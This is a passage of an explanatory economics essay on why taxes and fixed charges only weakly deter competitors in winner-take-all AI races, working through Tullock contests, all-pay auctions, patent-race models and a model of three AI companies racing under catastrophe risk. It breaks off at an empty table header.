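# Why raising costs weakly deters competitors in winner-take-all races

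## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In economics, a *contest* is a competition in which all entrants spend resources they cannot recover and the spending affects who wins. In a patent race, for example, every laboratory pays for its research, but only one gets the patent. A common claim in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) is that when the winner stands to gain an enormous sum, a tax or other added cost changes competitors' behavior very little until it grows so large that competing no longer makes sense.

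A hypothetical company expects to gain a trillion dollars if it is the first to build an AI system that can do most office work. It buys 100,000 specialised chips a year at $40,000 each. The government then taxes the chips, which raises the price by a quarter, to $50,000.

Ordinary economics predicts that the company will buy fewer chips. A company buys chips until the next one would bring in no more than it costs. Some of the chips this company bought before the tax were worth between $40,000 and $50,000 to it, and after the tax it has no reason to buy those. The trillion dollars explain why the company wanted so many chips, but whether it buys one more depends on what that chip would bring in and what it costs. So an extra billion dollars of cost can still reduce its purchases, even though a billion is small beside a trillion.

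A race may also differ because the value of a chip depends on how many chips the rivals have. Each extra percentage point of chance at a trillion dollars is worth $10 billion, and a company that cuts back alone gives up some of that chance. If all the rivals cut back in the same proportion, their chances stay roughly the same, and so does each one's motive for trying to get ahead. In the simplest contest models, a tax does not change competitors' total spending, tax included. A tax may also have little effect if chip makers cannot meet demand. A company may then be buying every chip it can get at a price well below what the last one is worth to it, so a moderate tax takes some of the difference without changing how many it orders.

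The *prize*, written V in formulas, is what the winner gains over the losers. It can be much smaller than the market at stake. If the first company to finish earns $1,000 billion and the runner-up earns $900 billion, the prize is $100 billion. In a *winner-take-all* contest, the winner gets all or nearly all of the prize. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether the race is winner-take-all.

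### Four outcomes

*Inputs* are the physical resources that competitors use, such as hours of chip use. *Spending* is inputs multiplied by their price, including any tax on them. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in a quantity when a price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of −1, a one percent rise in the price of chips reduces purchases by about one percent. For the company above, the 25 percent tax has the following results at three elasticities.

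| Elasticity of chip purchases | Chips bought | Spending, tax included | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $5.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| −1 | 80,000 | $4.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| −2 | 64,000 | $3.2 billion | $0.64 billion |

At an elasticity of −1, the company still spends $4 billion after the tax but ends up with a fifth fewer chips. So the tax has an effect if we measure chips, but not if we measure spending.

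The *date of arrival*, when somebody first reaches the goal, and the *number of competitors* also matter. If the work is a fixed amount of computation that takes 100,000 chips two years, it takes 80,000 chips two and a half years, or less if the company can make up for the missing chips with better methods or more researchers. A tax might drive out three of five companies without changing when the leader finishes.

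Much of the disagreement about whether costs deter competitors comes from confusing these outcomes. A finance ministry cares mainly about spending, because that is what it taxes. Someone who fears that AI will arrive before society can cope with it cares about when it arrives, and someone who fears monopoly cares about how many companies remain. A person who says a tax will not stop companies may be right about their spending but wrong about the inputs they use, or right about the leader but wrong about the rest.

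### Kinds of cost

A *per-unit cost* grows with the inputs that a competitor uses. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed one such cost, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Salinas forecasts that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. For a chip that draws one kilowatt and rents for two dollars an hour, the tax would add half a percent to the cost, far less than the quarter in the example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes a fixed tax per unit from a tax set as a percentage of value. As chips get faster, a fixed tax per chip adds less to the cost of each calculation, while a percentage tax rises with the price that buyers bid.

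A *fixed charge* is the same however many chips a competitor uses. Examples are a licence fee and a compulsory safety test that costs about the same for large and small models. A fixed charge does not change the price of another chip, so a company that stays in the race has no reason to buy fewer unless it is short of cash. The charge works through the *participation condition*, which requires a competitor's expected gain from entering to be at least zero. A company that plans to spend $8 billion for a one-in-ten chance at a $100 billion prize expects to gain $2 billion. A $1 billion fee would not change its plans, but a $3 billion fee would make its expected gain negative, so it would drop out.

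*Liability* is a cost that a company pays only if harm occurs, such as damages after its model helps someone shut down a power grid. A one percent chance of paying $20 billion is an expected cost of $200 million. The company can reduce that cost by taking more care, without buying fewer chips, so liability may change how competitors race more than how fast. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so one that expects either to win everything or to go bankrupt has little reason to worry about how much it would owe in bankruptcy. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the costs that developers leave out of their decisions about release and scale, and liability would have to make developers account for it.

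The last policy is a *tax on the winner's profit*, which reduces what competitors are willing to spend, because that profit is what they are spending money to get. A company with a one-in-ten chance at a trillion dollars should be willing to risk at most $100 billion, and a 50% tax on the prize lowers that to $50 billion. Public finance economists tend to like taxes of this kind. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, write that governments can tax rents, meaning returns above what is necessary to induce an activity, without distorting investment. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, similarly hold that a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, though they add that such windfalls are hard to capture. The winner's profit looks like a windfall only after the race is over. Their reasoning applies to a race only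 if the government also bears half of the costs, including those of the losers, who have no profit from which to deduct them.

### The 2026 debate over taxing compute

*Compute* is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Proposals to tax it spread beyond academia in the spring of 2026; the economist Anton Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that the idea had become much more mainstream within three months, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Most of its supporters in politics want money for people who lose their jobs. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, wants the revenue to go straight to the public. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) describes a House bill from Greg Casar and two other Democrats. Tokens are the small units of text or other data in which AI companies meter use, and the bill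 would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, with rates that rise as unemployment does. Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill combines an excise tax on data centre operators with the removal of several of their tax breaks; the Senate Finance Committee announced it in October in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists many more options without choosing among them, and points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. A smaller group wants a tax to slow things down. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling a compute tax a sensible lever for slowing automation, and objects to his view.

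The objectors mostly accept that a tax would slow AI, and they oppose it for that reason. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing compute with taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and prefer taxes on what consumers buy. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) makes the textbook argument that taxing something reduces its supply, and compute is an ingredient in drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that an American tax would send investment abroad and barely slow AI worldwide. Gordon and Patel see a conflict between supporters' aims of slowing AI and raising money, since a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base and a tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. The conflict is real but a matter of degree, as the table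 above shows. At an elasticity of −1, the government collects $0.8 billion and the company still has a fifth fewer chips.

Hardly anyone in this exchange argues from the special features of a race. Faivre and Cen come closest when they list, among the arguments against a tax, that companies may treat it as a fee and continue as long as paying it remains profitable. To address this problem, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a progressive tax on the compute that companies use for research and development with a hard cap above it and a further cap on single training runs. The essay considers a tax a poor tool for keeping training below a given size, because a rate that is too low might have little effect, and it expects the tax to slow companies less as they become willing to pay more. It also estimates that the final training run uses only about a tenth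 of all research and development compute, so a tax on that run alone would miss most of the compute used in the race. A tax on tokens would miss even more, because, as Faivre and Cen observe, it falls on the use of models and not on much of the work of developing them. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would avoid penalties on capability research and offer tax credits for safety research instead, because rules that burden only American companies look like a concession to China.

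### How large the added costs are

Arguments about deterrence often leave out the size of the cost. Scott Alexander estimated it for AI safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. The bills he considered, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would have the biggest developers publish their safety policies and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work and compared this with a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay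 would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1 percent. He guessed that a later round of rules, with outside audits and checks on the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.

These are a blogger's rough numbers, based on his own budget estimates and private conversations, and he considers that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. Even then, the cost would be well under half of the 25 percent in the opening example. He calculates from his figures that rules adding 1 to 2 percent to costs would reduce a tenfold American lead in the size of training runs to about 9.8-fold. This assumes that companies keep their spending constant and buy correspondingly less computing, an elasticity of −1.

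The 1 percent figure also applies only to the largest companies. The cost of testing is nearly fixed, so the same $25 million would add 25 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run. The bills Alexander discusses apply only to the biggest developers. A rule that also covered small developers would be a heavy expense for them and a trivial one for their largest competitors.

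## Contest models: why spending stays the same when costs rise

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model of *rent-seeking*, the money and effort that companies put into winning something like a government monopoly licence. In a *Tullock contest*, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total inputs, so a company that owns 30 percent of the chips in a race has a 30 percent chance of winning it. Corchón solves this model and several variants in *The theory of contests*. The solution explains how a tax can reduce the number of chips every company buys without changing how much each one spends.

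### Four companies and a trillion dollars

Suppose that n identical companies compete for a prize V. Each unit of input costs c, including any tax, and each entrant also pays a fixed charge F. If a company buys x units and its rivals buy Y units between them, it expects to gain

V · x/(x + Y) − c·x − F

The company keeps buying until one more unit adds no more to its expected winnings than the unit costs. An extra unit raises its share of the total by Y/(x + Y)², which is the derivative of x/(x + Y), so it stops where

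V · Y/(x + Y)² = c

The companies are identical, so in equilibrium they all buy the same amount. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no company can gain by departing alone.) The rivals then hold (n−1)x units between them, the total is nx, and the condition becomes (n−1)V/(n²x) = c. Solving for x gives

inputs per company: x = (n−1)V/(n²c)

spending per company: c·x = (n−1)V/n²

The price c appears in the first result and cancels out of the second.

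Suppose four companies compete for a $1,000 billion prize by buying chips that cost $40,000 each. Each company spends three sixteenths of the prize, $187.5 billion, which buys about 4.7 million chips. Its one-in-four chance of winning is worth $250 billion, so it expects to gain $62.5 billion after spending. A 50 percent tax then raises the price of a chip to $60,000. Each company still spends $187.5 billion, but the money now buys about 3.1 million chips, a third fewer. Its chance of winning and its expected gain stay the same.

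The companies at first respond strongly to the higher price. If three of them went on buying 4.7 million chips each, the fourth would do best to cut its own purchases to about 1.2 million, because the last chips it bought were worth only $40,000 to it. The other three have the same reason to cut. As they do, each remaining chip makes up a larger share of the total and is worth more to its owner. Once everyone has cut back by a third, the last chip is worth the $60,000 it costs, and the companies stop cutting. An economist who watched one company respond to a price that its rivals did not face would greatly overestimate the effect of taxing all of them.

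The government collects $250 billion from this tax, and the chip makers pay for it, because their sales fall from $750 billion to $500 billion. The four companies' expected profits don't change. They would still prefer an enforceable agreement to buy a third fewer chips without a tax. Each would then have the same chance of winning but spend only $125 billion, which would double its expected profit. Corchón points out that identical contestants would all be better off without the contest, because each spends money only to keep the chance it would have had anyway.

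Spending holds steady in a Tullock contest because only relative inputs matter, regardless of the size of the prize. A 50 percent tax would leave spending unchanged and cut chip purchases by a third whether the prize was $1 million or $1 trillion. The usual explanation, that an enormous prize makes costs irrelevant, is therefore wrong.

The result also holds when a company with twice a rival's chips has less than twice the rival's chance of winning. Corchón solves the contest for the case where each company's chance is proportional to its inputs raised to a power ε between zero and one. Each company then spends ε(n−1)V/n². If ε is one half, each of the four companies spends $93.75 billion, with or without a tax on chips.

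### Fixed charges and the exit threshold

A fixed charge F doesn't affect a company's decision to buy one more chip, only whether it enters the race. Before the charge, each company expects to win V/n and spend (n−1)V/n², which leaves V/n², so it enters only if F ≤ V/n². The table shows this threshold for a prize of $1,000 billion.

| Competitors | Spending by each | Total spending on inputs | Largest fixed charge that all will pay |
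|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250.0 billion | $500.0 billion | $250.0 billion |
| 3 | $222.2 billion | $666.7 billion | $111.1 billion |
| 4 | $187.5 billion | $750.0 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 5 | $160.0 billion | $800.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 10 | $90.0 billion | $900.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

With four companies in the race, a licence fee of $10 billion or $60 billion changes neither chip spending nor the number of competitors. Once the fee passes $62.5 billion, one company leaves. Each of the other three then has a one-in-three chance of winning and raises its chip spending from $187.5 billion to $222.2 billion. Total chip spending still falls, from $750 billion to $666.7 billion, because these increases don't fully replace the fourth company's spending. Chip spending and the number of competitors then stay the same until the fee reaches $111.1 billion, when another company leaves.

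In these models, the common claim that a cost does nothing until it becomes prohibitive describes fixed charges. Fixed charges are also a weak way to reduce total chip purchases. A fee just above $62.5 billion drives out one of the four companies, cuts total purchases by 11 percent, and collects about $187.5 billion from the three that stay. The 50 percent tax keeps all four companies in the race, cuts purchases by 33 percent, and collects $250 billion.

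The size of the prize matters here because the threshold is proportional to V. A fee that would drive everyone out of a race for $10 billion would deter nobody in a race for $1,000 billion. Corchón gets a related result by letting contestants choose between entering and earning a return ρ in a productive business. In the basic Tullock contest, the number who enter is the square root of V/ρ, and a fixed charge has the same effect as the forgone return. Quadrupling the charge therefore halves the number of competitors, but if the prize also quadruples, the number stays the same.

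The formula includes only money that a company has yet to spend. A company that has already paid for its chips compares a new fee with the full $250 billion that its one-in-four chance is worth, so a fee that would have kept it out at the start may not make it quit midway. The model also doesn't predict which of the four identical companies leaves.

### When the highest bidder always wins

In a Tullock contest, a company with few chips can still win by luck. An *all-pay auction* removes the luck because the highest bidder always wins, and every bidder pays. A bid here means whatever decides the winner, such as the quality of the model a company has built by a certain date.

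In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), Kaplan and Wettstein analysed this contest with spending limits that people can exceed by paying a penalty. For example, the party of Ehud Barak, who won Israel's 1999 election, paid a fine of $3.2 million for exceeding the spending limit and raising $1.2 million illegally. American baseball and basketball teams pay a luxury tax on payrolls above a ceiling. Like a tax, a limit of this kind makes high bids more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

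Suppose one bidder values the prize at $1,000 billion and the other at $800 billion. If the stronger bidder always spent $500 billion, the weaker one would spend slightly more and win. Neither can therefore spend a predictable amount, so in equilibrium each picks its spending at random, with set probabilities for different amounts.

The weaker bidder never spends more than $800 billion, because the prize is worth only that much to it. The stronger bidder can therefore guarantee itself a gain of $200 billion by spending $800 billion, and in equilibrium its expected gain is exactly $200 billion. The weaker bidder's expected gain is zero. A bidder who is willing to spend any of several amounts must expect the same gain from each, or it would drop the worse ones. So if the stronger bidder spends s billion, its chance of winning times 1,000, minus s, must equal 200. It wins if the weaker bidder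 has spent less than s, so the probability of that is (200 + s)/1,000. The same reasoning for the weaker bidder shows that the stronger one spends less than s with probability s/800.

The stronger bidder is thus equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $800 billion, and it spends $400 billion on average. The weaker bidder spends nothing a fifth of the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount in the same range, so it spends $320 billion on average. The stronger bidder wins 60 percent of the time.

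These results don't depend on the price of a bid. Che and Gale (2006) explain why in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, their reply to Kaplan and Wettstein's criticism of their earlier article. They treat each bidder as choosing how much to spend instead of how high to bid. Both bidders face the same costs, so whoever spends more also bids higher, however much a dollar buys. A tax that makes every bid 50 percent more expensive therefore leaves average spending at $400 billion and $320 billion and the odds at 60 to 40. If costs are proportional to bids, every bid falls by a third.

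The result also holds when contestants know only their own valuation of the prize. *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information* (Sela and Minchuk, 2021) shows this for any number of contestants. When the organiser multiplies everyone's costs by the same factor, a contestant with a given valuation still spends the same amount and expects the same gain.

How far bids fall depends on how costs rise with the size of the bid. If a model's quality grows with the square root of the computing behind it, a 50 percent tax still cuts computing by a third but cuts quality by only 18 percent. Quality falls even less if companies can substitute other inputs for the taxed one. Kaplan and Wettstein allow bidders to combine money with other kinds of effort, and they mention the University of Oregon, which obeyed the rules on recruiting athletes and spent $3 million on a football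 locker room. A company facing a tax on chips can hire more engineers, so its cost per unit of quality rises by less than the tax. Its total spending on chips, engineers and tax stays the same.

### Costs that narrow the leader's advantage

Total spending stays the same only if costs rise by the same proportion for every bidder. A larger increase for the leader can make everyone spend more.

*Caps on Political Lobbying*, the 1998 article by Che and Gale that began the exchange, had shown this for a cap that nobody can exceed. Without a cap, the two bidders in the example above spend an average total of $720 billion. If the government caps each bidder's spending at $390 billion, both spend exactly that, for a total of $780 billion, and each wins half the time. The weaker bidder holds back without a cap because the stronger one can always outspend it, and the cap removes that threat. A lower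 cap of $300 billion reduces the total to $600 billion, and a cap between $400 billion and $800 billion leaves the average total unchanged. Che and Gale suggested that a limit on each company's research spending could raise total spending in the same way and bring an innovation sooner.

Kaplan and Wettstein showed that the effect disappears if bidders can exceed the cap at a cost that is the same for both. Che and Gale replied that it returns if the two bidders start with different costs and the policy narrows the gap. Suppose two companies each value the prize at $1,000 billion, and the leader makes its own chips for $24,000 each while its rival buys them for $40,000. The table applies Che and Gale's formula to two taxes that each double the rival's price, one a percentage of a chip's cost and the other a fixed dollar amount per chip.

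| | Leader's cost per chip | Rival's cost per chip | Expected total spending | Leader's chance of winning | Expected total chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $24,000 | $40,000 | $600 billion | 70% | 20 million |
| Tax of 100 percent | $48,000 | $80,000 | $600 billion | 70% | 10 million |
| Tax of $40,000 per chip | $64,000 | $80,000 | $800 billion | 60% | 11.3 million |

Without a tax, the rival would never buy more than 25 million chips, because that many would cost it as much as the prize is worth. The leader could match that for $600 billion, so its expected gain is the remaining $400 billion. Under the percentage tax, both companies' costs double and the leader's advantage doesn't change. Under the flat tax, the leader would have to spend $800 billion to match the most its rival would buy, so the rival has less reason to hold back and both spend more.

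Even then the companies end up with 44 percent fewer chips, so anyone who measured only spending would conclude that the flat tax had backfired. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, proved that total inputs in a Tullock contest always fall when the cost of an additional unit rises for one or more contestants, whether or not the contestants are alike.

The same reasoning explains why Che and Gale find that a fine has no effect on total costs while a non-monetary penalty increases them. They consider two lobbyists, one of whom is better at raising money. If both exceed a cap and pay a fine, the better fund-raiser also raises the money for the fine more easily. The relative advantage stays the same, so neither lobbyist has a reason to change what they put into the contest. A prison term burdens both about equally, so the better fund-raiser's relative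 advantage shrinks, competition intensifies and the total cost to both rises, counting the risk of prison. Among AI companies, a fine would resemble the percentage tax in the table, and criminal liability for executives would be closer to the flat one.

A cap can also narrow the gap if bidders respond by shifting to another kind of effort. Che and Gale analyze a cap on money that constrains only the lobbyist who relies on money most. That lobbyist's costs rise while its rival's stay the same, total costs increase, and under mild conditions the weaker lobbyist wins more often. A cap on computing would fit this case if it constrained only the company with the most chips and that company's rivals depended more on research talent.

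### Taxes on the winner's profit

In a 1999 article on taxing rent-seeking, Glazer and Konrad worked out when a tax on companies in a contest raises revenue without reducing their effort or profits. The 50 percent tax on chips in the four-company example leaves each company's spending and expected gain unchanged but cuts the number of chips it buys by a third. For a tax on profits, the result depends on how the government treats the losers.

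If companies can deduct all their costs and the government refunds losses at the tax rate t, a profit tax multiplies each company's expected profit by (1 − t). The number of chips that maximizes expected profit before tax also maximizes it after tax, so each company still spends $187.5 billion. At a rate of 50 percent, the winner pays $406.25 billion on its profit of $812.5 billion, each of the three losers receives $93.75 billion, and the government keeps $125 billion.

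Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2012), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, set out Glazer and Konrad's version without refunds, in which the government taxes only profits that are not negative. The winner deducts its costs and the losers bear theirs in full. Winning is worth less than before, while losing costs as much as ever. The same steps as in the Tullock derivation show that each company spends

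(n−1)(1−t)V / (n² − (2n−1)t)

With four companies and a 50 percent tax rate, total spending is $120 billion, 36 percent less than without the tax. A 50 percent tax on the prize, with no deductions, has the same effect as halving V.

| 50 percent tax on | Spending by each of four companies | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $187.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Profit, with refunds to losers | $187.5 billion | $31.3 billion |
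| Profit, without refunds | $120.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| The prize, without deductions | $93.8 billion | $31.3 billion |

The last column matters for fixed charges. A licence fee of $25 billion would have driven nobody out before the tax, but it would drive a company out if the government taxed profits without refunding losses. Actual corporate taxes lie somewhere between the two kinds of profit tax. A company with other profitable businesses can usually deduct a failed investment from their profits, but a company with no other business has to carry its losses forward to future profits, which it may never make.

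A tax on chips or on the use of models also reduces the prize if companies expect it to continue after the race, because the winner will need chips to serve its customers. If the 50 percent tax on chips also took a tenth of the winner's later profits, the prize, V, would fall to $900 billion and each company's spending would fall to $168.8 billion. At $60,000 a chip, each company would buy 40 percent fewer chips than before the tax.

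### Assumptions behind constant spending

Under Tullock's formula, if all contestants cut their inputs in the same proportion, each one's chance of winning stays the same. Corchón calls this property homogeneity. Rising costs change spending when this property fails, or when the prize depends on how much the contestants do.

Jensen's model allows for a race with no winner by adding a constant to the total inputs, as if another entrant held a fixed number of chips. If that entrant holds 2.5 million chips in the four-company example, the 50 percent tax reduces each company's spending by 5 percent, from $170.5 billion to $161.8 billion, and its chip purchases by 37 percent. The chance that nobody wins rises from 13 to 19 percent.

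The prize may also grow with total effort, for instance because a better AI system would earn more. Corchón includes a prize of this kind. If each chip that any company buys adds $8,000 to the $1,000 billion prize, each company spends $234.4 billion before the tax and $216.3 billion after it, and chip purchases fall by 38 percent. In both variations, the tax reduces spending a little and chip purchases by more than a third. Constant spending is therefore a good approximation, though it slightly understates the fall in chip purchases.

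The result changes more in a contest where luck adds to effort. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) studies a very large number of contestants, each of whose performance is the sum of its effort and a random term. Contestants win if their performance exceeds a cutoff, which adjusts until a fixed fraction of them succeed. Costs are *convex*, meaning that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. When costs grow with the square of effort, each contestant's spending is proportional to the square of the prize and inversely proportional to the level of costs. If the prize doubles, spending quadruples, so it doubles as a share of the prize. A 50 percent rise in everyone's costs reduces both effort and spending by a third.

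Convex costs alone don't produce this. In a Tullock contest where costs grow with the square of inputs, each of n companies spends (n−1)V/(2n²), whatever the level of costs. The two models differ in how much another unit of input is worth when everyone cuts back. It becomes more valuable in a Tullock contest, because it is a larger share of a smaller total, but in Azrieli and Chambers's contest the cutoff moves down with everyone's effort, so another unit is worth the same as before. Which model fits AI depends on whether a company wins by having twice as many chips as its rival or by having a million more. The first seems closer to the truth, because companies and researchers usually compare training runs by their ratio, but nobody can observe the odds of winning directly.

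The calculations so far assume that contestants value the second $500 billion as much as the first. Dickson et al. instead assume that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. They find that contestants spend a smaller share of a large prize than of a small one, and may spend more on a small prize than it is worth. If the owners of AI companies value money this way, the $187.5 billion of spending in the example is too high. A fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies has less reason to value money this way than a founder whose whole fortune is in one.

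In the models, each company can also raise as much as it wants to spend. In the example, four companies each put $187.5 billion into a race that each will probably lose. If they can borrow the money and go bankrupt when they lose, they spend even more. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a 1995 contest model by Skaperdas and Gan in which entrepreneurs repay their loans only if they win. Two contestants each spend a third of the prize, compared with a quarter in a Tullock contest. By the same reasoning, four companies would each spend $428.6 billion, or $1.7 trillion in all, for a prize of $1 trillion, and the lenders would bear most of the loss. Few lenders would agree to that, and a company that can't borrow more has to pay any fixed charge with money it would have spent on chips.

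## Race models: how much later the finish comes

A Tullock contest gives each company's odds of winning but not the date when one wins, so we can't use it to tell whether losing a third of the chips under a 50 percent tax would delay the finish by a month or by ten years. Patent race models, which economists developed around 1980, add the date. The prize goes to whoever finishes first, and a company that spends more will probably finish sooner, though a rival that spends less can still win by luck.

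### Paying at the start or paying by the year

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each company pay once, at the start, for research that ends at a random time. A company that buys x units of input at a price of c finishes at a rate of h(x) per year. If its rivals finish at a combined rate of a, and the company discounts future money at a rate of r, it expects to gain

V · h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − c·x

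Without discounting, the fraction is the company's share of the total rate, so the race is a Tullock contest that also determines when someone finishes. The average wait for the first finisher is one divided by the total rate.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reply that reused Loury's title, had companies pay for research year by year until somebody finished. With x now standing for inputs per year and F for a fixed charge at the start, the expected gain becomes

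(V · h(x) − c·x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F

How much later the finish comes depends heavily on when companies pay. Suppose four companies compete for $1,000 billion, discount at 10 percent a year, and each finish at a rate proportional to the square root of their own inputs. Before any tax, each company's rate is 0.1 per year, so the first finish takes 2.5 years on average. Solving the two models gives these results.

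| | Before | Price of inputs up 50 percent | One of the four leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying at the start: spending by each | $80.0 billion | $77.1 billion | $95.1 billion |
| Paying at the start: expected finish | 2.5 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Paying yearly: spending by each, per year | $44.4 billion | $30.4 billion | $41.5 billion |
| Paying yearly: expected finish | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |

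The price rise delays the finish by about seven months when companies pay at the start and by more than fourteen when they pay yearly. Total spending hardly changes in either case. Companies that pay yearly cut their annual budgets by a third but expect to pay for longer, so each company's total changes by about one percent. Looking only at annual budgets would therefore exaggerate how much the price rise deters them. AI companies pay in both ways, since they build data centres before they have a model and pay for electricity, staff and rented computing as they go.

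As in the Tullock contest, the fixed charge F affects only whether a company enters. In the yearly version, each company expects to gain $111 billion before any fixed charge, so a licence fee of $100 billion would not change the speed or the number of competitors. A fee that drives one company out delays the finish by almost a year.

Loury found that each company invests less when it has more rivals, and Lee and Wilde found the opposite. In Loury's model, companies pay at the start, and each invests more when a rival leaves because its money is more likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, companies pay yearly, and each spends less when it has fewer rivals because it can take its time and working faster is expensive. In both models, though, the first finish comes sooner when more companies compete. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*,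 likewise found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the pace that is best for society.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) pointed out that in these early models, past research has no effect on a company's present chance of success, so no company can ever be ahead. Richard Gilbert's survey of the later work, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), describes models in which progress accumulates. If discovery is certain once a company has done enough work, a leader with a sufficient head start can guarantee a win, and its rivals may as well give up. The leader can ignore them, and new entrants who start far behind do not change its pace. A tax that drove out only companies that far behind would reduce the number of competitors without changing the finish date. The result is weaker when luck plays a part, and in a model by Doraszelski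 that Gilbert describes, the leader eases off, relying on what it already knows, while the follower spends more to catch up.

### Three AI companies and an 18-month race

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The model covers the period between the arrival of an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three companies each divide their compute among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

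Compute doubles every six months. The pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute that goes into research, so research capacity doubles every twelve months. (Progress also speeds up tenfold over the period because better models help with the research.) Getting from the first milestone to the second takes a fixed total of research capacity, added up over time. A company that puts a share x of its compute into research accumulates capacity in proportion to √x · (2^(T/12) − 1) over T months. Setting this equal to what the 18-month path delivers gives the arrival date:

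2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

A company that halves its research share to 25 percent finishes after 22.1 months. The delay is only 4.1 months because half the compute still gives 71 percent of the pace, and because a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches the later, harder stages.

Arriving first helps a company but does not guarantee that it wins. In Gan's *logit contest*, company n wins the prize with probability

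p = e^(−κT_n) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all companies)

where κ measures how much a head start is worth. Gan's value of 0.075 per month means that a lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Only differences between dates count. If a tax makes all three companies arrive four months later, their odds do not change, and neither does the advantage that any of them would get by moving a month ahead of the others.

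Only the danger of a catastrophe slows the companies down. Gan assumes that at full speed there is a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, that wipes out every company's stake. Slower research leaves more time for safety research, so each extra month removes some of the danger. A company slows down until another month would remove less danger than the month is worth to it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies, a month is worth only the 0.25 percent that discounting takes off future profits. Companies that race require each extra month to bring a reduction of 8.3 percent. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each company counts only a third of the danger that its research creates, and 7.5 points arise because the companies compete for the prize.

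| | Compute spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Each counts a third of the danger, but arriving early wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the racing is due to the prize depends on whether one removes the contest before or after making companies count all the danger they create. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39 percent, and the average is 65 percent. The order matters because a company that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to every gain from speed, including the prize. The order matters less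 for the finish date, since the contest accounts for 37 of the 51 months of difference if removed first and about 32 if removed second. The 37 months come from putting Gan's 3.1 percent into the arrival formula.

These percentages are limited evidence of how much the contest matters. Gan chose κ so that companies would put exactly half of their compute into research, so the contest's share is whatever discounting and unpriced danger don't explain. That share also depends on the assumed danger. At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, it falls to 69 percent if the contest is counted first, 20 percent if it is counted second and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, companies would put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize for arriving early. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies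 that a forecast for a full-speed race should be higher than one that also covers slower races. This is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how large the contest's role is.

### From a higher price to a later date

Gan does not model prices, but we can use the arrival formula to turn a price rise into a delay if we also assume that companies spend as much as before and buy correspondingly less compute. Companies do this in a Tullock contest, and Gan's contest is close to a Tullock contest. At the 50 percent research share, one percent more compute raises a company's odds by about 0.42 percent, much as in a Tullock contest where odds are proportional to inputs raised to the power 0.42. The table's middle column applies the formula with the research share held at 50 percent, and the last column lets companies move compute from customers to research.

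| Price of compute | Arrival, research share fixed | Arrival, compute taken from customers |
|---|---|---|
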